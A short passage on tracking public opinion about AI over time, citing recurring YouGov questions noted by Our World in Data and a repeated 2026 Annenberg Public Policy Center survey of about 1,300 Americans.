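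A firmer answer would require asking the same question, in the same words, every few months and in several countries. Our World in Data notes that such series are rare and counts among the few that exist two recurring YouGov surveys, which ask about jobs and about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about 1,300 Americans the same core questions on AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). If the center keeps repeating them, researchers will at least be able to see whether opinion shifts before or after the next law.
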